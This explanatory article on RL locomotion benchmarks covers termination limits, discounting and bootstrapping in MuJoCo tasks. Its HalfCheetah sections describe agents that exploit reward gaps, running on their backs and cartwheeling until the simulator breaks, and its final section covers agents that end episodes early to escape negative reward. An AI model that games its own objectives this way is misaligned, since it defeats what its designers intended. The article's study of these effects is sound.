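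The default limits should rule out one reported gait, a humanoid walking without using its feet. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, includes this gait. Batra and colleagues found it in 2024 with an algorithm that builds on Novelty Search, which rewards a learner for doing something it hasn't done before. They aimed to collect as many walking gaits as possible, whatever their initial scores.

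According to the measurements above, a Humanoid with no foot on the floor can keep its chest above 1.0 m only while it is in the air. Walking without using the feet therefore requires a lower limit, no limit, or a humanoid with different proportions. *AI Finds A Way* describes termination heights as making learning easier and reducing variance between runs, but also as filtering out solutions that work. The geometry supports the claim about filtering for Humanoid, where the limit rules out every gait on knees or hands. We can't tell from the geometry whether any of those gaits would have been fast.

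### Excluding a posture and specifying a gait

The healthy check tests a single state, whereas a gait is a pattern over time. Torso height does not indicate which foot lands first, how long both feet are off the ground, or whether the body faces its direction of travel. Sideways and forward walking can produce the same sequence of heights, so no height range can allow one and exclude the other. A narrower range would only make both harder.

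Some versions of the Ant task address this with extra reward terms. In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, the reward per step is the sum of the forward speed, a heading term, a small upright term, and the torso's height above 0.27 m. The heading term is 1 when the Ant faces the target direction and −1 when it faces the opposite way. Running backwards therefore lowers the reward by 2 per step, as much as losing 2 m/s of speed, so an Ant would do it only if it were at least 2 m/s faster that way. The upright term is only 0.1 when the Ant is upright and −0.1 when it is upside down, a difference equivalent to 0.2 m/s, so the minimum height has to keep the Ant off its back.

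The Ant task in Isaac Gym, a simulator from Nvidia, gives an all-or-nothing bonus for staying upright. In the code in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), the Ant gets this bonus only while its torso is within about 22° of upright. A separate heading bonus is full within about 37° of the target direction, shrinks beyond that, and turns negative once the Ant faces away. The Ant also gets a constant reward of 0.5 per step for staying alive and a penalty for falling below a minimum height.

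These reward terms penalize a posture, but a fast enough gait can make up for the penalty. A termination limit ends the episode as soon as the posture occurs, so the gait earns no further reward, however fast it is. Either can be set badly, but a bad penalty tends to produce an odd gait that someone can watch, whereas a posture excluded by a limit never appears in the results.

Even the longer list of terms doesn't specify a gait. An Ant that is upright and facing forward may trot, bound or drag a leg. How much the limits narrow the choice of gait depends mostly on the body. A Hopper has one leg, must stay within 11.5° of vertical and can't use its knee, so it can do little but hop or shuffle. Humanoid has 17 motors and is limited only by a height range, which leaves many more gaits possible. The 2017 obstacle-course experiments fit this pattern. The humanoid's gaits varied far more from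 seed to seed than those of the two simpler bodies in the same experiments, even though the training settings were identical.

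## Running on the back in HalfCheetah, and why Swimmer cannot fall

HalfCheetah has no healthy check, so the episode continues when the cheetah lands upside down, and the cheetah still earns reward for forward speed. In some training runs it has learned to move forward on its back, a gait known as back-running.

According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, HalfCheetah's settings include the termination condition, but none of the five settings it lists affects when an episode ends. The reward has only two terms, the forward reward and the control cost.

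The torso's angle is one of the 17 values in the observation, so a policy can tell which way up the body is. The reward doesn't depend on the angle, so an upright cheetah and an inverted one that move at 3 m/s with the same motor commands earn the same amount.

The forward reward at each step is the distance moved divided by the step's 0.05 s duration, so over an episode it adds up to 20 points per metre (before discounting), however the body moves. A cheetah that falls on its face and ends up half a metre further forward earns 10 points, less the control cost, while one that stands still earns nothing.

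### How a cheetah ends up on its back

The clearest case comes from Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay by a researcher who had worked on these algorithms at Google Brain. It includes a video of a HalfCheetah trained with Normalized Advantage Function, an algorithm that estimates how much worse each action is than the best one available. The cheetah ends up on its back and moves forward from there. Irpan offers a guess at how this came about:

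1. Early in training the policy acts almost at random, and falling forward turns out to earn more than standing still.
2. The policy repeats what paid, so it soon falls forward consistently.
3. It then finds that one large burst of force produces a backflip, which earns slightly more than the fall.
4. Backflipping becomes a habit too, and from then on most of the training data comes from a cheetah lying on its back.
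5. Learning to move forward from there is easier than learning to get up and run, so the policy learns that.

This is a reconstruction from the finished behaviour, and Irpan doesn't show the intermediate stages. It fits the reward formula, since each change in the list brings slightly more reward than the behaviour before it.

The flipped position also has to be stable, or the cheetah would often tip back onto its feet by accident. Such accidental recoveries are unlikely because the body moves only in a vertical plane. It can't roll sideways to get up, so it has to rotate its whole torso half a turn, end over end.

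There is some indirect evidence that a fallen cheetah settles quickly. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained four bodies in Bullet rather than MuJoCo, starting each episode with the joints at random angles anywhere in their range. Compared with the usual narrow range of starting poses, average return over ten seeds was 77% lower for Hopper and 76% lower for Walker2d, but only 29% lower for HalfCheetah and 8% lower for Ant. They attribute the smaller drops to the natural stability of HalfCheetah and Ant after they fall, which brings them to similar states from many different starts. The experiment varied the joints but not the torso's orientation, so it doesn't show how stable an upside-down cheetah is.

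### Why the policy doesn't learn its way out

Back-running is a local optimum because small changes to the policy lower the return, although a very different policy would do better. The reward lost while the cheetah turns over can be small, so it does not necessarily explain why back-running is a local optimum.

Suppose a cheetah earns 2 points per step on its back and could earn 4 per step with a good upright gait. Getting up takes 10 steps (half a second), during which the cheetah makes no progress and loses 0.5 points per step to the control penalty. The discount factor is 0.99.

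| What the cheetah does | Reward per step | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on its back | 2 | 200 |
| Gets up, then stumbles | −0.5 for 10 steps, then 0.5 | 40 |
| Gets up, then runs well | −0.5 for 10 steps, then 4 | 357 |

The policy has spent most of its training on its back, so it can't run upright. If it could, getting up would clearly increase its return. In this example, getting up helps only once the upright gait earns more than about 2.3 per step. A policy that learns to get up but not to run upright scores worse than before, so training undoes the change. The policy would need to learn both skills at about the same time.

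Instead of learning to get up, the policy could stop flipping at the start, since every episode begins with the torso within 0.1 radians (6°) of its normal angle. But a clumsy upright gait still gets less reward than flipping and then running on the back, so the algorithm keeps reinforcing the flip.

How often a run gets stuck probably depends on how the algorithm explores. Mania and colleagues found that their random search was less sensitive to the seed on HalfCheetah than on any other task. If some seeds had ended in a slow inverted gait and others in a fast upright one, the scores should have been more spread out. Random search, like evolution strategies, varies the policy's weights, which may have helped it avoid the inverted gait. This is weak evidence, though, because a score doesn't show whether the body was upright or inverted.

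### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have measured how common back-running is. Irpan gives no score or number of seeds for the run in the video, and no score for an upright run of the same algorithm. The claim that the inverted gait is slower therefore rests on Irpan's judgement and on the high scores that other algorithms reach upright. This evidence is probably enough to call the gait a poor solution, but it doesn't show how much worse it is than running upright.

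Other papers report the fall that comes before running on the back. *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper on separating exploration from learning, found that a cheetah running too fast might fall, so the return can drop suddenly close to the best policies. In *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020), which used a planner that chose actions by simulating many random sequences, the cheetah tended to turn upside down as its speed increased. Good runners, like untrained policies, therefore risk flipping, but they lose much more by staying down.

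One search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no new case of a cheetah that learned to run on its back from the standard reward. The gait may still occur, since most papers report returns averaged over several seeds, and a cheetah on its back would only be one low score in that average.

In the nearest recent case, researchers asked for the flip. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) describes behaviours in words, such as a two-legged robot flipping over or standing normally, and uses an AI model to write a function that detects a flipped cheetah. The function returns 1 if the torso angle is more than 90° from zero in either direction. If the cheetah's angle keeps accumulating over full rotations, as Hopper's and Walker2d's do, the function also counts a cheetah that has flipped once and landed on its feet as upside down.

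### Cartwheels at 50 metres per second

Cartwheeling can also outscore upright running. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and how far ahead to plan) of PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict how the body will move and plans its actions from those predictions. Some of the tuned agents learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel, and a chain of cartwheels builds up far more speed than running.

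The best five agents in one of the team's tuning runs averaged returns of about 50,000, compared with around 10,000 for typical tuned agents that didn't roll. At 20 points per metre, 50,000 points means covering 2.5 km in a 50-second episode, or 50 m/s (180 km/h). MuJoCo recalculates HalfCheetah's motion every 0.01 s, so at that speed the body travels half a metre between calculations, and the simulated contacts with the floor are probably inaccurate. In some runs the simulation became unstable and broke, and Lambert and colleagues give an example of the warning, issued 40.42 seconds into the simulation.

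One tuning method let agents go back to an earlier configuration when they did badly. It reliably produced fast runners, but none learned to cartwheel, because a cartwheel begins as a stumble and the method kept replacing agents that stumbled. Ending the episode at every fall would probably have had a similar effect.

Flips also appear at ordinary speeds. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) rewarded the cheetah for learning many distinguishable behaviours, not for moving forward. In episodes of 100 steps (5 simulated seconds), the cheetah learned forward flips, backflips and triple backflips, so a cheetah that is already turning can pass through the upside-down position and out again.

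That seems to conflict with *When to Ask for Help* (2022), whose modified HalfCheetah task treats any state with the torso tilted more than 120° as irreversible, even though its designers made the motor commands five times stronger. An agent in that task could ask for a reset, which put it upright again. Both could be right if a cheetah in mid-flip keeps turning while one at rest on its back can't start a turn. But the designers labeled these states irreversible without measuring whether the cheetah could recover from them.

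### Exploit or legitimate answer

There is a good case that back-running is a legitimate answer to the stated reward. The formula rewards forward speed at low torque, and the cheetah achieves some of that on its back without relying on a simulator bug. The documentation gives the goal as running forward as fast as possible, with no condition on posture. If the designer leaves posture out, the learner can't be faulted for ignoring it.

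The opposing view is that the designers clearly wanted the cheetah to run on its feet, and that an inverted cheetah earns reward only because the formula has a gap. Lambert and colleagues take this view of the cartwheel, which they call exploitative.

Irpan's distinction between reward hacking and poor exploration is more useful here because it separates back-running from cartwheeling. Irpan uses "reward hacking" for a clever solution that earns more than the one the designer intended. Back-running earns less, so Irpan classes it as a failure of exploration. Better exploration should make back-running rarer and cartwheeling more common. A better algorithm alone therefore can't ensure an upright gait, and a researcher who wants one has to make posture part of the task.

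The 2020 planning experiments gave the torso's inclination more weight in the reward and ended a run once the cheetah tilted more than 90° either way, in effect adding a healthy limit to HalfCheetah. In *Habitats* (2026), a system that generates its own reward functions produced one for crawling. It rewarded speed, penalized a torso above a low threshold and included an orientation penalty to suppress tumbling and flipping. Another of the system's rewards produced a cheetah that hops on the spot. The body can crawl and hop as well as run, and the standard reward favors running only by rewarding speed.

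Changing the forward reward itself is harder. Irpan points out that HalfCheetah's reward is shaped, meaning that it gives credit for partial progress, so a policy gets some reward for falling forward. A sparser reward might not give credit for the fall, but it would also give an untrained policy much less to learn from. Irpan reproduces a plot of ten HalfCheetah runs with a sparser reward, and about a quarter of them scored close to zero.

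### Swimmer has nothing to fall from

Swimmer has no limits either, but it can't turn upside down as HalfCheetah can. It moves through a viscous fluid in a horizontal plane, and it can turn to face backwards only within that plane. Gravity acts at right angles to the plane, so it can't pull the body over. *Optimal Actor-Critic Policy with Optimized Training Datasets* (2021) describes Swimmer's state with ten variables, none of which is a height or a tilt: the position and velocity of the body's centre in the plane, its angle and rate of turn, and the angles and speeds of its two joints.

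Swimmer policies fail differently. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) investigated why standard reinforcement-learning algorithms barely reached a return of 100 and often plateaued at around 40, while methods that search directly over policies passed 300. The best published score they found was 362, from Mania and colleagues' random search. Good policies swim like a snake, while poor ones throw the tail forward for a burst of speed and then get stuck. In one case, which is the closest Swimmer comes to a fall, the body folds into a U shape and its speed drops to zero.

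The cause is the discount factor. Suppose the throw earns 40 points spread evenly over the first 30 steps and nothing afterwards, while the snake-like gait earns 0.3 points per step for all 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Undiscounted return | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the tail, then stays stuck | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Swims like a snake | 300 | 30 | 286 |

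With a discount factor of 0.99, the stuck swimmer earns the higher discounted return. Franceschetti and colleagues conclude that the algorithms do find the best behaviour for the discounted return, which they are trained to maximize. The behaviour looks like a local optimum only because researchers score it by the undiscounted return. When Franceschetti and colleagues raised the discount factor to 0.9999, all four algorithms they tried scored above 300, though two were somewhat unstable.

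*Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) supports the same diagnosis with a different method. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,000 example policies to predict a policy's undiscounted return, then used its predictions to improve five random starting policies. All five ended up outperforming three standard algorithms.

The same fix would probably not stop back-running. In the HalfCheetah example above, the upright gait already has the higher return at a discount factor of 0.99, because both gaits give steady reward and getting up takes only half a second, but the policy hasn't learned it.

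Swimmer's reward also depends on where the simulator measures speed. It measures at the neck, the joint nearest the front, which jerks forward when the swimmer throws its tail. Franceschetti and colleagues note that other researchers removed the problem by measuring speed at the head instead, without changing the discount factor.

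## How ending an episode works as a penalty

The reward formulas have no penalty for falling, but a fall ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. The size of that loss depends on the discount factor and on how good the policy already is, so it changes during training.

### Termination as a state that pays zero

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, use the absorbing state introduced earlier to write the return of an episode that ends after step T in the same way as that of an endless one:

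return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T + 0 + 0 + 0 + …

A Hopper whose episode terminates at step 300 scores the same as if it had lain on the floor from then on and earned no reward. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy example motions, gives a character that falls zero reward for the rest of the episode. The paper describes this as reward shaping that discourages unwanted behaviour.

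The critic learns the cost of falling through bootstrapping, which means using its own estimate for the next state in place of rewards it has not yet seen. After each step the algorithm computes a target,

y = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × Q(next)

and moves the critic's estimate for the state and action just taken toward y. Here r is the reward for the step, Q(next) is the critic's estimate of the return from the next state onward, and "terminated" is 1 if the healthy check failed and 0 otherwise. On an ordinary step the target is r + γ × Q(next). On a step that fails the healthy check it is just r. The penalty for falling is the part that drops out: the discounted return that the body would have gone on to earn.

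Suppose a Hopper moves at 2.5 m/s and earns 3.5 per step, and its critic correctly predicts a return of 350. If the next action keeps the torso within the limits, the critic's target is 3.5 + 0.99 × 350 = 350. If the torso tips past 11.5° at the same forward speed, version 5 gives only the forward reward, and the target is 2.5. The critic learns that the second action is worth about 350 points less than the first, although the two rewards differ by only 1.

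### What a fall costs

The discounted sum of a constant reward is the reward per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the reward per step. The table excludes control costs.

| Policy | Reward per step | Steps it would have lasted without this fall | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Hopper | 1 | 10 | about 10 |
| Hopper standing still | 1 | no limit | about 100 |
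| Hopper moving at 2.5 m/s | 3.5 | no limit | about 350 |
| Humanoid standing still | 5 | no limit | about 500 |
| Humanoid running at 4 m/s | 10 | no limit | about 1,000 |

The penalty grows as the Hopper becomes more skilled. An untrained Hopper that would have fallen ten steps later anyway loses little by falling now, so trying new movements does little to reduce its return. A skilled Hopper loses much more, so a small gain in speed rarely justifies more falls. Suppose a change of gait adds 0.1 m/s but brings a small chance of falling on each step. For the Hopper that earns 3.5 per step, the change raises the return only if it causes fewer than about one fall in 3,500 steps. For a Hopper that earns 1 per step, the limit is about one fall in 1,000 steps.

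The discount factor matters just as much. By falling, the same skilled Hopper would lose about 35 points at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 3,500 at 0.999. Researchers usually choose the discount factor to make training stable or to set how far ahead the policy looks, but it also determines the size of the penalty for a fall.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Hopper in 300-step episodes and gave the policy the remaining time as an extra input. The policy learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". The penalty for falling is the forgone return, which shrinks to nothing as the limit approaches. With ten steps left, a Hopper that earns 3.5 per step can lose at most about 33 points by falling. Hopper's forward reward adds up to 125 points per metre, so a leap that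 carries the body an extra 27 cm makes up for the fall.

All of these figures compare falling with staying up. A fallen body would lose most of that return even if the episode continued, because it would no longer be hopping. Termination only takes away whatever it could still have earned on the floor. In the HalfCheetah example above, running upright earned about 400 and running on the back 200. A good runner that flips over therefore loses about 200 in the standard task, and would lose 400 if a healthy limit ended the episode. A Hopper that can do nothing useful on the floor loses about the same amount either way. For such a body, termination mainly saves samples, and it changes which gait is best only if some gait outside the limits would have earned a high return.

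### Adding a constant to every reward

The healthy reward is a constant, and adding a constant can change which policy is best. If a researcher adds c to the reward on each of an episode's T steps, the return changes by

c + γ·c + … + γ^(T−1)·c = c × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

Adding a positive constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank in HalfCheetah, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps and, at a discount factor of 0.99, every policy gains about 100c. In Hopper, the episode ends when the body falls, so a policy that stays up longer gains more.

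The table compares two invented policies at a discount factor of 0.99. One earns a reward of 3.5 per step from speed but falls after 100 steps, while the other earns 2 per step and stays up for all 1,000.

| Constant added per step | Fast, falls at step 100 | Slow, never falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222 | 200 |
| 1 (Hopper's healthy reward) | 285 | 300 |
| 5 (Humanoid's healthy reward) | 539 | 700 |

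The fast policy has the higher return without the constant reward, even though it falls, but a constant of 1 puts the other policy ahead. Both policies run exactly as fast as before, and the added reward doesn't measure speed or posture.

Adding a constant c to the reward can change how policies rank because only the steps before the fall receive it. If the absorbing state also gave a reward of c, every policy's return would rise by c / (1 − γ) no matter when it fell, and the ranking would not change. A healthy reward of 1 with nothing after the fall therefore ranks policies the same way as no healthy reward and −1 on every step after the fall. At a discount factor of 0.99, those −1 rewards add up to a single penalty of 100 at the fall.

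Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed the healthy reward from Hopper, Ant and Humanoid because they wanted to study safety separately, and that constant reward would already have given the learner an incentive to avoid falling.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much a program can learn from a constant reward alone. In imitation learning, a program learns from recordings of an expert. One popular method trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's steps from the expert's, and rewards the learner for steps that look like the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with an untrained one that gave the same output for every step, so the learner received the same positive reward whatever it did. On Hopper it still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score.

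The learner had no information about forward movement and could increase its return only by staying within the healthy limits. The score matches the healthy reward for standing still through a full episode, so the policy probably learned little more than to stay up, though Kostrikov and colleagues do not describe the gait.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for imitation learning, shows the effect in an environment with three states. The learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. When every step gives a reward of +1, the best policy is to last as long as possible. Subtracting 2 from each reward, so that every step gives −1, makes it best to end the episode immediately. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias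 and termination bias, and traces both to the zero reward that the software implicitly assigns to the terminal state.

When rewards are positive, ending an episode is a penalty even if the episode ends in success. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach a block as quickly as possible, using a reward that could never be negative. The arm failed completely despite 600 expert demonstrations, because finishing the task would have stopped its reward. The walking tasks avoid this problem because crossing a healthy limit never counts as success.

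### Why a time limit must not count as a fall

The formula that penalizes a fall gives the wrong target when an episode ends at a time limit. The Hopper that earns 3.5 per step is still hopping at step 1,000, so the correct target is still 350, but an algorithm that treats truncation as termination sets it to 3.5.

The observation does not include the time, so the critic is trained on almost the same state with a target of 350 in mid-episode and 3.5 at the limit, and it learns a value in between. As a rough estimate, treating the time limit as a 1-in-1,000 chance of the episode ending on any step lowers the predicted return from 350 to about 318. With 300-step episodes, the chance is 1 in 300 and the prediction falls to about 263, a quarter too low.

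The error affects good policies most, because a Hopper that falls at step 50 never reaches the time limit. Pardo and colleagues saw this pattern on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, where standard Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) often did as well at first as a version given the remaining time as input, but then levelled off. They attribute the plateau to more episodes reaching the time limit as the policy improved.

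The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a fall, which adds the critic's estimate for the fallen state to the target for the falling step. Because the episode stops there, no data on what follows can correct that estimate, which is extrapolated from similar states. A torso at 0.69 m is much like a torso at 0.71 m, so the estimate would probably be close to the value of a healthy state, and the fall would carry almost no penalty.

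The correct rule is therefore to bootstrap at truncation but not at termination. The Farama Foundation gives this as a one-line fix, which multiplies the next state's value by 1 − terminated instead of 1 − done.

The rule assumes that the time limit is only a convenience for training. Pardo and colleagues distinguish this from tasks that really do end after a fixed time, where reaching the limit is a true termination and the policy needs to know how much time remains. Their Hopper learned to dive, which was right for a 300-step contest but would be wrong for a robot that has to keep moving.

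For tasks without a real deadline, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" reports training PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes and testing it for up to a million steps, with ten random seeds per task. PPO did significantly better when it bootstrapped at the time limit than when it did not, even when the standard version trained on full 1,000-step episodes. With bootstrapping, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or more than two hours of simulated time, from training episodes of only 200 steps. This is strong evidence that an agent does not need long training episodes as long as its critic estimates the value of what comes after them.

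A wrong target does further harm in experience replay, where an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them repeatedly. The share of steps that end at a time limit changes as the policy changes, so old steps become misleading. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in a small grid world, where larger stores of old steps had made learning much worse. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, learning was much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

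Reda and colleagues ran a similar test in Bullet, again with ten seeds, using TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored steps. Bootstrapping at the time limit improved results significantly, most of all for Ant and HalfCheetah, which they attribute to how readily those two bodies reach the limit. HalfCheetah always reaches it, so every one of its episodes ends with a wrong target if the algorithm treats the time limit as a fall. Hopper and Walker2d often fall before the limit, and in those episodes treating the ending as a fall gives the right target.

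This also affects comparisons between tasks with and without healthy limits. If an old program treats termination and time-limit truncation alike, the error affects HalfCheetah's scores from the first episode, but Hopper's only once it has learned to stay up.

### Termination as a constraint

So far the penalty has been a side effect of stopping the simulation. Sun, Xu and colleagues use it deliberately in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021). They start from a constrained decision process, in which a learner maximizes reward while keeping a separate cumulative cost within a budget. The Hopper task fits this form if each step that fails the healthy check has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero.

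From any such problem they build an early-terminated version without a separate constraint:

1. The process keeps a running total of the cost.
2. While the total is within the budget, the body moves and earns reward as before.
3. Once the total exceeds the budget, the body enters an absorbing state and receives a terminal reward, rₑ, that the designer chooses.

Their Proposition 1 states that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy in the early-terminated version is also the best for the constrained problem. The proof covers problems with a fixed number of steps, deterministic dynamics and undiscounted rewards.

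A policy that stays within the budget never triggers early termination, so it earns the same return in both versions. A policy that breaks the budget earns its reward up to that point plus rₑ. The best return in the early-terminated version is therefore the larger of the best return among policies that keep to the budget and the best return among policies that break it, including rₑ. Lowering rₑ reduces only the second of these, and because rewards are bounded, a low enough rₑ makes it smaller than the first.

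In the standard MuJoCo tasks the terminal reward rₑ is zero, and the proposition does not guarantee that this is low enough. In the earlier table, without a healthy reward, the fast Hopper that fell after 100 steps beat the slow one by 222 to 200. The terminal reward would have to be below about −60 for the slow one to win, because discounting reduces a reward at step 100 to about 37% of its original value. With a healthy reward of 1, a terminal reward of zero was already low enough.

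A terminal reward of zero also fails as a penalty when continuing the episode would earn a negative total reward (see the next section). Sun and colleagues' maze task, for instance, gives a reward of −0.1 for each step that does not reach the goal, and they set rₑ to −10 there and to −1 in their other tasks. In their tests on three navigation tasks, lower terminal rewards led to more cautious policies, with lower cost but also slightly lower reward.

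Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best policy would satisfy it anyway, and tight if it changes which policy is best. They classify the healthy limits of Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid as loose. If that is right, the limits only speed up learning. But nobody can be sure of the best unconstrained gait for these bodies, and HalfCheetah's high-scoring cartwheels give reason to doubt the classification. If Walker2d could build up speed by tumbling, it would break its angle limit, and the constraint would be tight.

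### How low the terminal reward has to be

Proposition 1 does not give a value for the terminal reward, but Thomas and colleagues derive one for a slightly different setup, in which an unsafe state is absorbing and gives a reward of −C on every step forever. Zero reward after a fall is the special case C = 0.

Their argument compares the worst safe outcome with the best unsafe one. A body that stays safe earns at least the minimum reward, r_min, on every step. A body that has passed the point of no return might still earn the maximum, r_max, on each step until it falls. If the fall comes within H steps, the safe choice is always better as long as

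C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The table applies this formula with a discount factor of 0.99, assuming a forward reward between 0 and 4 per step and leaving out the control cost.

| Steps from the point of no return to the fall | No healthy reward | Healthy reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | C above 0.42 | C above −0.58, so zero is enough |
| 50 | C above 2.61 | C above 1.61 |

A C of 0.42 is equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 42, and a C of 2.61 to one of about 261. The healthy reward lowers the required C by exactly 1, consistent with the constant-shift argument. With a healthy reward, the ordinary stopping rule is enough if the fall is quick. If the fall is slow, the rule isn't guaranteed to be enough, but it may still work because the formula assumes that the body runs at top speed until it crashes and that the safe alternative never moves.

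Thomas and colleagues set H to 10 in all their experiments. In Hopper that is 0.08 simulated seconds, during which a body in free fall drops about 3 cm. A toppling Hopper may well pass the point of recovery more than 0.08 seconds before the episode ends, in which case the formula would need a larger H and a larger penalty.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument. Any penalty above a finite threshold makes every optimal policy safe, and the threshold depends on the longest time to failure, the reward and the discount rate. It grows exponentially with the time to failure, so it can be extremely large for a learner that discounts heavily. The factor γ^H in the formula above has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an H of 50, the 2.61 in the table becomes about 772.

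### Penalties that follow the critic

A designer who wants a stronger deterrent can subtract a fixed amount from the reward when the agent falls. The Ant experiment described earlier subtracted 300 for a flip. Its reward was often about 1 per step, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the agent would have lost a return of about 100 anyway, and the penalty raised the total loss to about 400.

A fixed termination penalty is hard to choose because the value of continuing changes during training. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) explains that the best policy may still enter unsafe states if the penalty is too small, while learning takes longer if it is too large.

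The simplest example is a chain of four states in which each move gives a reward of −1. An unsafe end lies one move from the start, and the goal lies two moves away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe end is no more than 1, the best policy goes there, since a total reward of −1 or higher is better than the −2 for reaching the goal. The unsafe end becomes the worse choice only when its penalty exceeds 2.

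For the general case, Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove how low the reward at unsafe states has to be. The bound depends on the range of rewards, the longest time a policy might take to reach an end, and how much the learner's actions affect where it ends up. The last two are difficult to measure, so their algorithm estimates the penalty as the gap between the highest and lowest returns the critic has predicted so far. The penalty grows as the critic's predictions spread out, and the designer doesn't have to set it.

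Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, a toolkit for training humanoid robots, also use the critic but aim for a penalty that stays constant relative to continuing. They point out that a fixed penalty has to be lower than the critic's value for every state in which an episode can end. Otherwise falling is better than going on. Their value-bootstrapped termination changes the reward on the last step to

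final reward = r + γ × V(final state) − σ

where V is the critic's estimate and σ is a positive constant. The second term gives back the return that termination would normally remove, as though the episode had continued. The third makes a fall slightly worse than continuing. For a good ending, such as reaching a goal, the formula adds σ instead, and for a time limit it leaves σ out, which is the same as ordinary bootstrapping at truncation.

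The next table shows how much a body gains or loses under each rule by ending the episode instead of continuing. The numbers are illustrative because Zhao and colleagues apply σ after rescaling all rewards to a standard size.

| Discounted value of continuing | Ordinary termination | With a fixed penalty of 10 | Value-bootstrapped, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | −350 | −360 | −5 |
| 10 | −10 | −20 | −5 |
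| −30 | +30 | +20 | −5 |

Only the last rule makes falling worse than continuing in every row. But it no longer penalizes a skilled policy more than a beginner for falling.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that σ = 5 shifts the critic's values by 500, which is 5 divided by 1 − 0.99. The formula subtracts σ only once per episode, so a shift that large would have to come from feedback. The critic probably values the final state much like the states just before it, whose values already include the subtraction, and each update then subtracts σ again. The actual penalty would lie between 5 and 500, depending on how sharply the critic distinguishes a fallen body from one that is about to fall. Zhao and colleagues also warn that errors in the critic can feed back into its own targets, and they advise lowering σ if the critic's error rises after a user switches the method on.

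Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a simulated Booster T1 humanoid robot has to stand up from a fallen position. Across five seeds, more episodes ran to the time limit than with a hand-tuned termination penalty, and the results varied much less between seeds. They also report that the same σ works across all their tasks, which range from walking to dancing on two robots. However, the five-seed comparison covers only the stand-up task, and they report no test of other values of σ, so their evidence shows that σ = 5 is workable for several tasks but not how much the choice matters.

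## Why agents end episodes early when rewards are negative on balance

A fall ends the episode, so the agent receives no further reward. This normally deters falling because the expected sum of future rewards is positive. When that sum is negative, ending the episode raises the return, so the termination rule encourages falling.

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained a biped and a quadruped in MuJoCo. They rewarded forward speed and subtracted small multiples of the squared joint torques and squared impact forces. They also added a constant to the reward at each step, 0.2 for the biped and 0.05 for the quadruped. They warned that without it, the penalties could teach a policy to end each episode as quickly as possible.

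The paper reports no run without the constant, so this warning is untested, but the paper's cost weights make it plausible. For the quadruped, an impact force of about 7 newtons cancels the 0.05 constant (assuming standard units), and an untrained, flailing body will often hit the ground harder than that.

In the same paper, a biped that had to get up off the floor received a reward that could never exceed zero. The reward was the negative squared distance between its head and a height of 1.5 m, so the biped lost almost 2 points per step when its head was 10 cm off the floor. This reward had no added constant and didn't need one, because the rule that ended an episode at a minimum height applied only to the walking tasks, so the biped couldn't escape the penalty by staying down.

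### What a random policy earns

At the start of training, the forward reward averages roughly zero, so the sign of the total depends on the healthy reward and the control cost. If a policy samples each motor command uniformly from −1 to 1, the average squared command is 1/3. Ant has 8 motors and a control-cost weight of 0.5, so its control cost averages 0.5 × 8 × 1/3 ≈ 1.33 per step, more than its healthy reward of 1.

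| Task | Control cost per step | Healthy reward | Total without forward movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.001 | 1 | +0.999 |
| Walker2d | 0.002 | 1 | +0.998 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 5 | +4.91 |
| Ant | 1.33 | 1 | −0.33 |

Among these tasks, only Ant has rewards that are negative on balance. An Ant that acts randomly and makes no forward progress loses 333 points over a full episode, but only about 7 if the episode ends after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the losses are 33 and 6. The shorter episode has the higher return in both cases, so training reinforces the actions that ended it.

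Some algorithms instead start by sampling commands from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the software clips those commands to the allowed range, the average squared command is about 0.52 and the Ant loses an average of 1.06 reward per step.

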